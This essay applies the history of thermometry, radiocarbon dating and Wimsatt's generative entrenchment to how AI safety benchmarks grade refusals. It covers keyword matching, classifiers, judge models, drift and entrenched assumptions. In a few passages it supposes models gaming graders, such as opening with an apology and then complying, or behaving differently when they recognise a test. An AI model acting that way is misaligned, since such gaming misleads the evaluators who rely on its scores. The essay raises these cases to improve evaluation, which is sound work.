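Comparing test results with real use still requires a way to grade replies. OpenAI used the same language model to grade both simulated and real replies, so the comparison couldn't show whether that model recognises unsafe replies. People could check the grades, but they disagree about what is unsafe, so someone would have to decide whose judgement to trust.

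Every new kind of measurement has this circular problem. To check whether an instrument tracks a quantity, researchers want to compare its readings with the quantity's true values, but they can only get those values from an instrument.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang examined how scientists dealt with this problem when measuring temperature. In an interview on The HPS Podcast, *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he describes getting stuck on how anyone knows that a thermometer is correct. Evenly spaced marks on a mercury thermometer are correct only if mercury expands by the same amount for each degree. Testing this means plotting the volume of mercury against the real temperature, which requires a thermometer that one already trusts. A theory of heat could predict the expansion instead, but testing the theory also requires a trusted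 thermometer.

NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course notes on the book, gives the general form. Researchers want to know a quantity $X$ that they can't observe, so they infer it from something they can observe, $Y$, using a law:

$$X = f(Y)$$

Finding by experiment the function $f$ that relates $X$ and $Y$ would require values of both, but the values of $X$ are unknown. For a safety benchmark, $Y$ is the score and $X$ might be a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Nobody has a list of models' true tendencies to plot against their scores.

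The choice of $f$ matters. Suppose someone marks thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water so that they all read 0°C in freezing water and 100°C in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol thermometer reads 44°C and the water thermometer 26°C.

### From sensation to fixed points

People first judged warmth by feel. They then built thermoscopes, glass tubes in which a liquid rises as it gets warmer. A thermoscope has no numbers, so it can show that one room is warmer than another but not by how much. At first, the only reason to trust it was that it usually agreed with what people felt.

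Thermoscopes nevertheless came to correct people's sense of hot and cold. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives a single reading for the lukewarm water, so scientists came to trust it over their hands.

To put numbers on a thermometer, instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. They disagreed about which events did. Proposals listed in NYU's notes include melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a person could bear to keep a hand in. Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman used his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

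Boiling water caused trouble as a fixed point for thermometers for over a century, although it had seemed a good choice. In 1776, the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on thermometers, which found that even the best makers' instruments differed by 2 or 3 degrees Fahrenheit at the boiling point. According to the University of Cambridge's *Royal Society committee on thermometry*, the committee traced much of this to two causes. Water boils at a higher temperature when the air pressure is higher, so the committee set a standard pressure and gave a formula for correcting to it. The mercury in a thermometer's stem could also be cooler than the mercury in its bulb, so the committee recommended surrounding the whole column with boiling water or steam. It still found day-to-day differences that it couldn't explain.

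One member, Jean-André De Luc, discovered a worse problem when he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The purified water didn't boil until 112°C. Later experimenters heated water to 200°C without boiling it.

Scientists kept using the boiling point because these conditions were easy to avoid, and because they switched to measuring the temperature of the steam above the water, which varied much less. In the 1880s, John Aitken found that even steam was reliable only by luck. In dust-free air, steam can cool below its usual condensation temperature without turning into water. Nobody had thought to filter the air, and ordinary air contains enough dust to prevent this.

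### Regnault's test of agreement

Fixed points didn't settle how to measure the temperatures between them. De Luc tested thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He calculated that equal amounts at freezing and boiling should end up halfway between, at 40 on the scale he used. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. The chemist John Dalton rejected that assumption, and neither man could test it without a trusted thermometer.

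In 1847, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published a test for thermometers that needed almost no theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another when he varied details that shouldn't matter. Chang calls this requirement "comparability".

| What Regnault compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Mercury thermometers made of four kinds of glass | At 250°C on an air thermometer, they read from 250.05 to 253.00 |
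| Two of those mercury thermometers at a higher temperature | At 350°C on the air thermometer, they read 354.00 and 360.50 |
| Air thermometers filled to different densities | Up to 340°C, they differed by at most 0.3 degrees |
| An air thermometer and one filled with another gas | At about 320°C, they differed by almost 3 degrees |

Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test because changing the glass altered the reading by several degrees. Air thermometers passed, and he used no other kind above 100°C from then on. The test relies on only one assumption about heat, which Chang calls the principle of single value: a real property can't have two different values in the same situation.

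Regnault built mercury thermometers into the air thermometer that replaced them, using them to correct for the small amount of air in its connecting tubes. Although mercury thermometers were flawed, he could use them here because they were accurate enough at the tubes' low temperatures and because he checked the final readings of the whole instrument.

Passing the test didn't prove that air expands evenly. If two types of thermometer had each been consistent but disagreed with each other, the test couldn't have shown which was right. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* puts it, "There was no final proof", because Regnault could always have varied something else, so at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

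### Kelvin's absolute scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. His first attempt, in 1848, used a theory of engines in which heat is never used up. He gave up that theory after James Joule convinced him that engines convert heat into work, and in 1854 he proposed a new definition. For an ideal engine that takes in heat $Q_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and gives out heat $Q_2$ at temperature $T_2$,

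$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}$$

Nobody can build such an engine, because it would need to run without friction or any other loss. A thermometer filled with an ideal gas would give the same temperatures, but no real gas is ideal either. Joule and Thomson therefore measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, which an ideal gas would not do, and used the results to correct the air thermometer. At 300 degrees above melting ice, the correction was about 0.4 degrees.

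They had measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, so the correction depended on the scale it was meant to correct. NYU's notes describe how Hugh Callendar and Henri Le Chatelier dealt with this. They wrote the behaviour of a real gas as

$$pv = (1-\varphi)RT, \qquad \varphi \approx 0.001173\,\frac{p}{p_0}\left(\frac{T_0}{T}\right)^3$$

where $p$ is pressure, $v$ is volume, $R$ is a constant, $p_0$ is standard pressure and $T_0$ is the temperature of melting ice. The small number $\varphi$ measures how far the gas is from ideal. The method is to calculate $\varphi$ with the uncorrected temperature, use it to correct the temperature, and repeat.

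For example, suppose a gas at standard pressure has twice the volume it had in melting ice, and take melting ice to be 273.15 degrees. Treating the gas as ideal gives a temperature of 546.30. Using that value in the formula for $\varphi$ and correcting gives 545.74. Repeating the correction with 545.74 changes the answer by only about 0.0002 degrees. The ideal-gas estimate was slightly wrong, but it was close enough to produce a much better one.

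The corrections aren't guaranteed to shrink like this. Chang considers the method successful if the corrections get smaller for each gas and thermometers with different gases end up agreeing. Joule and Thomson stopped after one correction, so they had shown neither result.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. NYU's notes quote his definition, in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to better serve goals of inquiry such as consistency, precision, scope and the ability to predict new results. He leaves truth off the list because people would already need to know the true values to judge a measure by it.

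A thermoscope can correct the sensations that gave people a reason to trust it, because it only has to agree with sensation in most cases, such as the difference between ice and a fire. Chang calls this the principle of respect. A new standard should agree with the old one as far as is plausible, but the old one can still be wrong. Where they disagree, people can compare them on other grounds, such as consistency. In the three-bucket experiment, the same water feels warm to one hand and cold to the other, while the thermoscope gives consistent readings.

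Some stages only add to the previous one, as when instrument makers put numbers on a thermoscope. Chang calls this enrichment. Other stages change what the earlier standard implied, which he calls self-correction. His example is a pair of scratched glasses that still let him see well enough to notice their scratches.

Iteration can also fail. In the interview, Chang gives the example of alchemy. Alchemists made many useful discoveries but never achieved their central aim of making gold. He also concedes that there is no fixed method for getting from one stage to the next, and that his account of this step is vague.

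### A procedure for benchmarks

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, use the thermometer as a model for AI evaluation and recommend refining metrics repeatedly. Chang's history suggests a more specific procedure:

1. Adopt a provisional measure and publish the reasons for it, including the clear cases that it gets right.
2. Look for disagreement within the measure by changing details that shouldn't matter, as Regnault changed the glass. Then compare it with measures that work in a different way.
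3. Revise the measure, while keeping its agreement with the old one on the clear cases.
4. Check that the revision gains something specific, preferably something named in advance. It might grade more consistently, separate models that used to tie, work in more languages, or predict a result that the old measure missed.

The second step requires at least two ways of measuring the same thing, and there may be only one. *Position* (Herrmann, Lange and colleagues, 2024), a critique of experimental practice in machine learning, quotes Chang's advice that a good way to find where knowledge is weak is to ask how one would measure a concept in every circumstance where people use it. For example, testers have several ways to grade a refusal in a single reply, but they may have none for an agent that carries out the first 20 steps of a harmful task and then stops.

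The target of a measurement can change too. Weidinger and colleagues describe how car safety first focused on driver error, then on how well the car protects its occupants, and later, in Europe, also on pedestrians and cyclists. They suggest that results from real use could change AI tests in a similar way. For example, if users often misunderstand code that works, a benchmark should test whether the code is readable as well as whether it runs.

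### Scoring refusals

For most replies, a person can tell at a glance whether a model refused a request. This judgement is the starting point for measuring refusal, as the feeling of warmth was for measuring temperature. But it is too slow for tens of thousands of replies, and tired graders may be inconsistent.

#### Keyword matching

A keyword search counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that". It is reasonable to adopt this method provisionally because it costs almost nothing to run, it always gives the same reply the same grade, and its grades match people's judgments of ordinary refusals.

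The search fails a version of Regnault's test, because rewording a refusal as "Let's talk about something else" changes the grade but not the meaning. It also makes the opposite mistake, counting a reply as a refusal when it begins with "I can't help with that officially" and then gives full instructions. Perfect repeatability didn't reveal either fault, because running the search twice on the same text gives the same grade even when that grade is wrong.

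Comparison with another method does reveal them. When Gringras replaced a phrase search with a language-model judge, the two methods' agreement was only 0.35. Measures of this kind usually subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In an invented example, a phrase search labels 40 of 100 replies as refusals, a judge labels 30, and they agree on 70 replies. The agreement expected by chance is $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.54$, so $\kappa = (0.70 - 0.54)/0.46 \approx 0.35$, which is a poor score even though the graders agree on most replies.

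A low score shows that at least one method is often wrong, but not which one. To find out, someone has to read the replies on which the methods disagree. The principle of respect helps here. People can easily see that "Let's talk about something else" is a refusal, and a grader that gets such cases wrong has lost the agreement with human judgment that justified using it.

#### Trained classifiers

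HarmBench corrects the main fault of the phrase search by using a classifier, a model trained on examples to sort replies into categories. The classifier uses the whole reply, so it can detect a refusal in unfamiliar words or a polite opening followed by real help.

A classifier copies systematic mistakes in its training labels, and good results on familiar kinds of reply don't show that it works on new kinds. Thermometers also failed in unfamiliar conditions. Johann Gmelin, travelling in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120°F from a thermometer whose mercury had frozen (NYU notes). He wrote that the thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". Similarly, a classifier trained on short chatbot replies will grade a long record of an agent's actions even if no one has checked it on such records.

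A yes-or-no grade also leaves out how much help the model gave. A reply that names a general approach and one that gives complete instructions may both count as compliance.

#### Graded rubrics checked against people

A rubric describes what each grade means, and a person or a language model applies it. HELM's two judges use a five-point scale, so they can separate partial help from full help. Having two judges also lets evaluators check every reply for disagreement.

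The five grades are in order, but the steps between them may not be equal. In this respect the rubric is more like a thermoscope than a thermometer. An average treats the steps as equal. If the grades count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 1 the safest, a model that always gets the middle grade averages 0.5, and so does a model that gets the top grade half the time and the bottom grade otherwise. But if a middle-grade reply is nearly as useful to an attacker as the worst one, that grade should perhaps count as 0.2, which would lower the first model's average to 0.2 and leave the second's at 0.5. To justify the spacing, researchers would need evidence about how much each grade of reply helps an attacker.

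Checking a judge against people tests whether it applies the rubric as they would. Yu and colleagues found that their judge agreed with an expert 77% of the time, but they compared only 30 replies, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%.

Agreement with people can't be the final standard either, because people sometimes contradict one another and themselves. A judge might deserve more trust than a person on some replies, just as the thermoscope did in the lukewarm bucket. To test this, researchers could have several experts rate the same replies twice. If the experts change their minds about a group of replies and side with the judge after discussing them, that is some evidence for the judge. If the experts firmly agree with one another and the judge differs, the judge is probably wrong.

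Some researchers have kept using older methods after newer ones appeared. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, for example, still used string matching for two of their eight benchmarks in August 2026.

### Agreement on the wrong quantity

Graders can agree because they share a mistake. Suppose two judges each misgrade 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, both misgrade the same reply only 1% of the time, but if they make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are both wrong 10% of the time. Language models trained on similar text may well be closer to the second case, so agreement between HELM's two judges is weaker evidence that the grades are correct than agreement between a judge and a person.

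The best reply is to compare methods that are likely to fail for different reasons. *Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), which applies the history of temperature to psychology, recommends paying more attention to robustness, meaning that different methods give the same result, and studying the causal mechanism behind a measurement. For a request to write a program, researchers could compare a judge's grade with the result of running the program in a sealed test environment, because the two methods are unlikely to produce the same error.

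Even wide agreement can depend on a condition nobody has noticed, as the steam point depended on dust. Several graders might agree about refusals today only because current models refuse in similar ways. A new model that pretends to comply but gives useless instructions could make them disagree. Researchers can look for such conditions by writing unusual replies for the graders to score, roughly as Aitken did by removing the dust.

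Some philosophers raise the more basic objection that a process can settle on a stable answer without reaching the truth. Chang thinks stability is valuable because people can build on it. He even holds that absolute temperature has no real values until scientists have worked out how to measure it. That view may be defensible for an abstract quantity, but it is much less plausible for harm, since someone whose savings are stolen has lost them whether or not graders are consistent. Successive correction can make the grading of replies more trustworthy, but showing that the grades track harm requires comparing them with outcomes.

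### Attributes without stable laws

Thermometry succeeded partly because, under ordinary conditions, water boils at nearly the same temperature everywhere and gases expand in a regular way. Psychological attributes may not have such regularities. *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology* (2024) describes finding them as an intrinsic challenge for the field, because the effects of psychological causes depend heavily on context and the attributes themselves change. Psychologists also rely on people's reports of experiences that nobody else can observe, whereas two physicists can look at the same thermometer.

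The paper studies Gustav Fechner, a German scientist who tried to measure sensations in the nineteenth century. Fechner had one regularity to work with. Ernst Heinrich Weber had found that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus, $\Delta R$, is a constant fraction of the stimulus $R$:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{R} = c$$

If someone can barely notice 2 grams added to a 100-gram weight, they will need about 4 grams added to a 200-gram weight to notice a difference. To build a scale from this, Fechner had to assume that people share the same basic physiology. The paper treats that assumption as an idealisation but still counts his work as a successful first step in a longer process.

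Some of these difficulties don't arise with AI models. Anyone can read a model's reply, so researchers don't depend on private reports. They can also run identical copies of the model on the same prompt a thousand times, which no psychologist can do with a person. But refusals have no known counterpart of Weber's law. Comparing two models' scores also requires an assumption like Fechner's, that each item works the same way for both models, and the HarmBench audit found signs that some items don't.

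One answer is that temperature didn't start out as an obvious quantity either. Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, argues that scientists could distinguish thermometers from thermoscopes only after Joseph Black's work around 1760. He thinks this history is a better guide than abstract theories of measurement to whether mental attributes are quantities. So the lack of a law at the start doesn't prove that researchers will never find one. *Heating up the measurement debate* adds that good science can begin with fairly bad measurements, and that the science's explanatory success can later help justify them.

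That reply needs some evidence of success, and widespread use isn't enough. Eronen (2024) observes that criticism of psychological measurement has had few if any practical consequences, and that the measurements remain important in science and society. People may keep using a measure because it works or only because they have nothing else.

Psychiatrists have faced a similar worry because each edition of their diagnostic manual changes the categories. Chang told a group of them that such changes are acceptable if each one builds on what came before. Some also feared settling on a stable scheme that wasn't the best one, and he replied that it would still have some value.

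Work on benchmarks can continue despite the lack of laws, but researchers should limit their claims. With a well-checked rubric, they can say that one set of replies was safer than another, but not yet that one model is twice as safe as another, or that a rise in score from 0.80 to 0.85 is as large a gain in safety as a rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

### Models that adapt to the measure

AI developers train models and choose between them partly by their benchmark scores, so a fault in a benchmark can change the models it measures. Measurement can also disturb its object in physics. De Luc, for example, had trouble because putting a thermometer into purified water let air back in, but the water had no tendency to produce the reading that someone wanted.

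For example, if a developer rewarded a model whenever the keyword search found a refusal, the model could learn to open every reply with an apology and then comply. Its score would rise, and the search would become a worse measure than when the developer adopted it.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this general problem a "measurement trap" and traces it to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are assessed begin to optimise for the metric. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how its diesel cars ran during them. Adaptation can also be accidental. OpenAI disclosed that several standard benchmarks had ended up in GPT-4's training data by mistake.

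The article overstates how quickly models adapt when it claims that they do so during evaluation and improve immediately. On most benchmarks, a model's weights stay fixed during the test, and adaptation happens when the developer trains or selects the next version. A model that recognises the test can behave differently during it, but it isn't learning from its score.

The delay lets testers keep a second grader and a set of items private, and compare public and private gains after each release. If, for example, a model's score rises from 0.80 to 0.95 on the public grader but only from 0.80 to 0.84 on the private one, much of the public gain probably comes from adaptation to the public grader. Issues in Science and Technology similarly argues that a metric's decay shows how competition among developers affects their models.

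If developers learn their scores from a private grader and choose models accordingly, they will slowly adapt to that grader too. And if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, both graders may correctly report a safe reply, so comparing them won't reveal this. Testers then have to observe the model in a different situation.

Despite this objection, iteration can still work for benchmarks, but it lacks a guarantee that thermometry had. Regnault could take years over his experiments because air would behave the same way afterwards. A benchmark's developers have to find and correct a fault before models change enough to create a new one. If they can't, successive versions may never converge, however careful each revision is.

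### Telling progress from drift

A benchmark drifts when its scores change meaning without becoming better evidence. This can happen without anyone deciding on it, for example if a company updates the language model that the benchmark uses as its judge.

Testers can detect drift by storing old replies and grading them again. Suppose an old model scored 0.90 with the old grader, and a new model scores 0.85 with the new grader. Safety seems to have fallen by 0.05. If the old model's stored replies score 0.80 with the new grader, the change splits into two parts:

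$$0.85 - 0.90 = \underbrace{(0.85 - 0.80)}_{\text{change in the model}} + \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.90)}_{\text{change in the grader}}$$

The new model is 0.05 safer by the new grader's standard, and the new grader is 0.10 stricter than the old one. This split is less exact if the new grader is stricter with some models than with others, so it helps to grade several models' replies with both graders.

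This calculation shows that the grader changed, but not whether it improved. By Chang's goals, replacing the phrase search with a judge is progress if the judge gives reworded refusals the same grade, still gets the clear cases right, and explains the old errors. Gringras's change of method meets this standard reasonably well, because a known weakness of phrase searches plausibly explains the findings that the change overturned. If a developer changed graders and reported only that its model now scored higher, readers would have no reason to call the change progress.

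Consistency is the easiest improvement to achieve and the least convincing by itself, since a grader that marks every reply as safe is perfectly consistent. Better prediction is harder to fake, especially when researchers state the expected result in advance. If a new rubric predicts experts' grades on unseen replies, or misbehaviour in real use, better than the old one did, it probably measures something that the old one missed.

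Each revision should also change the results less than the last, as the corrections to the gas thermometer did. If the third version of a rubric reorders the models as much as the second did, the process hasn't converged. The models may be changing too quickly, or "refusal" may cover several things that no single scale can capture. The HarmBench audit suggests the second explanation for at least the copyright items. In such a case, Chang would advise choosing a new starting point, for instance by grading each type of request separately.

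Changes in values need to be treated separately from corrections to the measurement. A developer may decide that its model should discuss drug doses with nurses, and revise the rubric to stop counting such replies as harmful. The new scores would reflect a new view of what the model ought to do, and comparing graders can't show whether that view is right. A benchmark's developers can state the change and publish scores under both rubrics, so that readers don't mistake a new policy for a more accurate measurement.

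## How assumptions become entrenched, and when that is justified

When a team revises a benchmark's grading rubric, it usually keeps the test items, the judges and the assumption that refusing a harmful request is the safe response. It has to keep some things fixed because nobody can question every assumption at once. But after relying on an assumption for years, people may treat it as established even though nobody has tested it.

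Archaeologists know this problem well, because they reconstruct whole societies from a few walls, bones and pots. In *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, Chapman and Wylie (2016) use "scaffolding" to mean everything that lets researchers treat such remains as evidence, including theories, background knowledge, technical skills, professional networks and institutions. All of it is provisional, but archaeologists can't learn anything from the remains without relying on it.

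### From bones to evidence

In the 1820s, William Buckland found a skeleton covered in red ochre in Paviland Cave in Wales, buried with worked ivory. People took it at various times for a customs officer whom smugglers had murdered, a witch, and a woman who had followed the Roman army. By 1913, researchers had established that the "Red Lady" was a man. In the 1960s they placed him in the Upper Palaeolithic, and Chapman and Wylie give the skeleton's age as about 26,000 years.

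Buckland couldn't have learned this from the bones alone. Researchers first had to understand how cave deposits form, develop ways of dating bone, and learn to distinguish stone tools from naturally broken stones. Museums and universities also had to employ people to do the work. Once these methods and institutions existed, though, the bones limited what anyone could go on believing. Remains mean nothing without interpretation, but they can overturn an interpretation that everyone accepts. Chapman and Wylie call this the paradox of material evidence.

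In a review also titled *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, Leonelli traces the idea to the work of several philosophers, including Toulmin's warrants (which license a step from evidence to a claim), Chang's epistemic iteration, and William Wimsatt's study of how scaffolds help cultures develop.

The same analysis applies to safety scores. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.94 on HarmBench is evidence of a tendency to refuse harmful requests only if one accepts Stanford's procedures for running the test, the grades of two language models, and a definition of harm taken from four companies' policies.

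Currie (2017), in an essay on Chapman and Wylie's *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*, points out a weakness in the scaffolding metaphor. Builders take scaffolding down when they finish, but archaeologists never stop depending on theirs. The same is true of benchmarks. For example, HELM's score will depend on its two judges for as long as anyone uses it.

Currie also borrows a contrast from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Tall, skinny arguments go from one foundation to a conclusion through a single series of steps, so they fail if any step fails. Short, stocky, tangled arguments draw on several kinds of evidence and can survive the loss of one. The four-link chain from a HarmBench score to a release decision is tall and skinny. A second argument for its weakest link would strengthen it, but only if the two arguments didn't depend on the same judge.

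### Radiocarbon dating

Radiocarbon dating depended on an assumption that was reasonable, widely used and wrong. Willard Libby developed the method at the University of Chicago in the late 1940s. Cosmic rays produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in the atmosphere. Plants absorb it, and animals get it by eating plants. After they die they absorb no more, and half of what they contain decays every 5,730 years. The age of a sample is therefore

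$$t = \frac{5730}{\ln 2}\,\ln\frac{N_0}{N} \approx 8267\,\ln\frac{N_0}{N}$$

where $N$ is the proportion of carbon-14 in the sample today and $N_0$ is the proportion when the organism died.

Nobody can directly measure $N_0$, the amount of carbon-14 a sample originally contained. Libby assumed that the atmosphere had always contained the same proportion of carbon-14, so he could use a modern value for $N_0$. He tested the method on objects of known age, such as wood from Egyptian tombs, and the results agreed within the fairly large errors of early measurements.

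Tree rings provided a better test, because researchers can find a ring's age by counting, without assuming anything about carbon-14. A tree adds one ring a year, and each ring stops absorbing carbon soon after it forms. By matching the ring patterns of living and dead trees, researchers can extend the count back thousands of years. In 1958, Hessel de Vries showed that the level of carbon-14 had varied. In the 1960s, Hans Suess used bristlecone pines from California to work out corrections for several thousand years.

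For example, a piece of wood with half the modern proportion of carbon-14 seems to be 5,730 years old. If the atmosphere contained 8% more carbon-14 when the tree was alive, which is close to what tree rings show for that period, the real age is

$$8267 \times \ln\frac{1.08}{0.5} \approx 6{,}370 \text{ years}$$

An 8% error in the assumption therefore makes the wood seem about 640 years too young.

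#### Which conclusions had to move

Many archaeologists had believed that the practice of building large stone tombs spread to western Europe from the eastern Mediterranean. The corrected dates showed that some tombs in Brittany were well over a thousand years older than the Egyptian pyramids. Some had also credited the design of Stonehenge to influence from Mycenae in Greece, but the new dates showed that its largest stones had stood for centuries before Mycenae became powerful. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew described the consequences in *Before Civilization* (1973).

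Dates for Egypt and Greece came mainly from Egyptian written records, so they did not change. Western European dates depended on radiocarbon and shifted earlier together. The order of events within western Europe therefore mostly survived, but conclusions that compared western Europe with Egypt and Greece failed.

An error in a safety benchmark could have a similar pattern. If HELM's judges are too lenient with every model by the same amount, correcting the error won't change the ranking of models. But any claim that compares a score with something outside the benchmark, such as a release threshold or a rate of harm among users, will have to change.

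#### From cure-all to ordinary tool

Currie divides the history of radiocarbon dating in archaeology into three phases. At first, archaeologists hoped it would replace their speculative estimates with objective ones. Then, in a period of crisis, they found problems and adapted the method to their own materials. Finally, it became one line of evidence among several, with no special authority. Chapman and Wylie conclude more generally that a technique from another field rarely settles an archaeological question without a lot of further calibration. They contrast radiocarbon with lead isotope analysis, which British researchers used to study the origins of Bronze Age copper objects and then argued about for years.

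Safety benchmarks are probably in the second phase. Researchers have found many faults in them, but nobody has a calibration curve that converts a refusal score into a rate of harm.

Laboratories still report a "conventional" radiocarbon age that uses Libby's original half-life of 5,568 years and assumes a constant atmosphere, although they know both are wrong. Archaeologists then convert this figure to a calendar date with the latest calibration curve. Changing the convention would make new results hard to compare with decades of published ones. Keeping it does little harm because users know about the error and can correct it, which is true of few entrenched assumptions.

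### Why some assumptions become hard to change

In the opening chapter of *Beyond the Meme* (Love and Wimsatt, 2019), a collection on cultural evolution, Wimsatt explains his concept of generative entrenchment. An element of a system is deeply entrenched if so many other things depend on it that changing it would cause trouble throughout the system. Such elements tend to last, whether or not they are still the best choice.

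Screw threads are a simple case. Imperial and metric fasteners don't fit each other, and replacing either system would mean replacing the machines and parts designed around it. Another case is the old practice of storing years as two digits in computer programs. Thousands of programs relied on two-digit years, which made the practice expensive to change. As 2000 approached, companies had to rewrite huge amounts of software because "00" could mean either 1900 or 2000.

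An element quickly becomes harder to change as more things depend on it. For a rough calculation, suppose that each dependent has a 95% chance of surviving a change to the element, independently of the others. The chance that all of them survive is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ with 10 dependents and $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$ with 50.

Entrenched elements sometimes change, usually because the replacement still does the old job. Wimsatt's example is IBM's 7090 computer, which used transistors where the earlier 709 had used vacuum tubes. It was six times faster and cost half as much, but it was logically identical, so existing programs ran on it immediately. IBM released it only a year after the 709, which had come four years after the 704 and could also run the 704's software.

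How hard it is to change an assumption reflects how much people have built on it, not how likely it is to be true. The two are easy to confuse because true assumptions also usually attract users and last a long time.

Wimsatt adds that people can use an old technology as a "black box", without knowing how it works. This is mostly a benefit, since nobody could master every component of a computer. But someone who downloads a benchmark and uses it this way also adopts its developers' assumptions without seeing them.

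### Earned trust and mere repetition

Using a benchmark without noticing a problem is some evidence for its main assumption, because a false assumption may cause visible trouble. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely that trouble is. Suppose that people notice no problem in 99% of uses if the assumption is true, and in 95% if it is false. Each problem-free use then multiplies the odds that the assumption is true by only $0.99/0.95 \approx 1.04$. A test like the one with tree rings might give a favourable result 95% of the time if the assumption is true and 5% if it is false, so passing it multiplies the odds by 19. It would take about 71 problem-free uses to provide as much support as one such test, and they would all have to be independent, which they are not if they repeat the same procedure on similar models.

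Repeated success on a test can leave a false assumption in place, as an example from medical imaging shows. A model trained to find collapsed lungs in X-rays did very well in testing, but it had learned to spot the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. Repeating the test would have given the same good result, but performance fell by more than 20% when images containing drains were excluded.

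Leonelli reports that Chapman and Wylie list five conditions for robust evidence. These conditions make a good checklist for deciding whether an assumption is justified. The questions here adapt them to benchmarks.

| Condition | Question | Calibrated radiocarbon dates | HELM's HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Have people tested the background knowledge in its own right? | Physicists measured the decay rate separately | The judges date from 2024, and someone would need to check them on newer models' replies |
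| Causal anchoring and independence | Does a known process produce the result, and do the checks rely on different processes? | Decay produces one result and tree growth the other | A model can pass a copyright item because it never memorised the text, and many other refusal tests also use language-model judges |
| Conceptual independence | Could a check succeed if the assumption were false? | Counting rings doesn't assume constant carbon-14 | Most similar tests also assume that refusing is safe |
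| Grounds for calibration | Is there something to correct the readings against? | Rings of known age | Nothing yet for harm to users |
| Addressing divergence | When results disagree, does anyone find out why? | The disagreement led to the calibration curve | An audit found separate attributes, but the headline score is still one average |

HarmBench's score does badly on this list as a measure of harm, but much better as a record of whether models refuse plain requests, because people can check that by reading the replies.

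The evidence used to check an assumption also needs to be checked. A tree can occasionally skip a ring or grow two in a year, so an error in the bristlecone record could have produced a false correction. Researchers later built separate records from European oaks, and these supported the main result.

#### Assumptions nobody notices

A checklist only helps with assumptions that someone has written down. Chapman and Wylie warn that careful testing and cross-checking don't guarantee that a field will correct its deepest assumptions. In archaeology, some of these assumptions went unrecognised until feminist, Indigenous and other critics challenged them. The critics noticed them partly because their experience was different.

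Language may be a comparable case in AI safety. Almost all existing safety tests are in English, so anyone who applies their scores to a product used worldwide assumes that the model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili or Thai as it does in English. A team that works only in English may never think to question this. A user who gets a dangerous answer in Thai would notice the problem at once, but the benchmark's developers have no way of hearing from that user.

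### How safety benchmarks become entrenched

Much of the evidence on how benchmarks gain influence comes from *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. The researchers followed citations in both directions from one well-known critical paper and excluded papers whose main purpose was to propose or use a benchmark. The review is therefore a good guide to the kinds of fault critics have found, but it can't show how common those faults are.

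#### Copied items

Building a test from existing items takes far fewer resources than writing new ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from other domains. They also cite research showing that documentation usually explains how to use a dataset but often omits its shortcomings.

Safety researchers also reuse test items, as in HELM Safety, which draws on five existing tests. Reused items can keep a wrong label, as happened with the factual questions that Gringras first used to measure sycophancy.

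Copying items between benchmarks can also make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose two suites of 100 items each share 30 items, and results on different items are unrelated. Across many models, the two scores will still correlate at about 0.3 because they include the same 30 results. Someone who didn't know about the shared items could think the suites confirm each other.

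#### Leaderboards and past models

Each model added to a leaderboard makes the test harder to change. For HELM's HarmBench results, replacing both judges would mean grading 32,400 replies (400 from each of 81 models) twice, for a total of 64,800 grades. This is tedious but feasible if HELM has stored the replies. Replacing the items is harder, because someone would have to run all 81 models again, and developers withdraw old models from service.

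Developers have their own reason to keep a test: to claim that a new model is safer than the last one, they need results for both on the same items. The comparison is legitimate, and switching tests at each release would make it impossible. But each release also adds more results that couldn't be compared with those from a new test.

Commercial and career incentives also help entrench assumptions about benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as part of companies' marketing, and report concerns that publication in AI research increasingly depends on leaderboard results. A researcher who shows that a popular test is faulty may also devalue their own earlier results on it.

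#### Company thresholds

In 2025, several developers strengthened their safeguards partly because of their models' scores on tests such as virology questions. Once a test helps trigger safeguards, replacing it becomes awkward. If a company drops a test that its model has just failed, outsiders will reasonably suspect that it wants to avoid the consequences.

Some rigidity is justified, because a company that can choose a new test after seeing the results has made no real commitment. But rigidity can also keep an outdated test in place. For example, a company may hesitate to retire its virology questions even after every new model outscores the experts.

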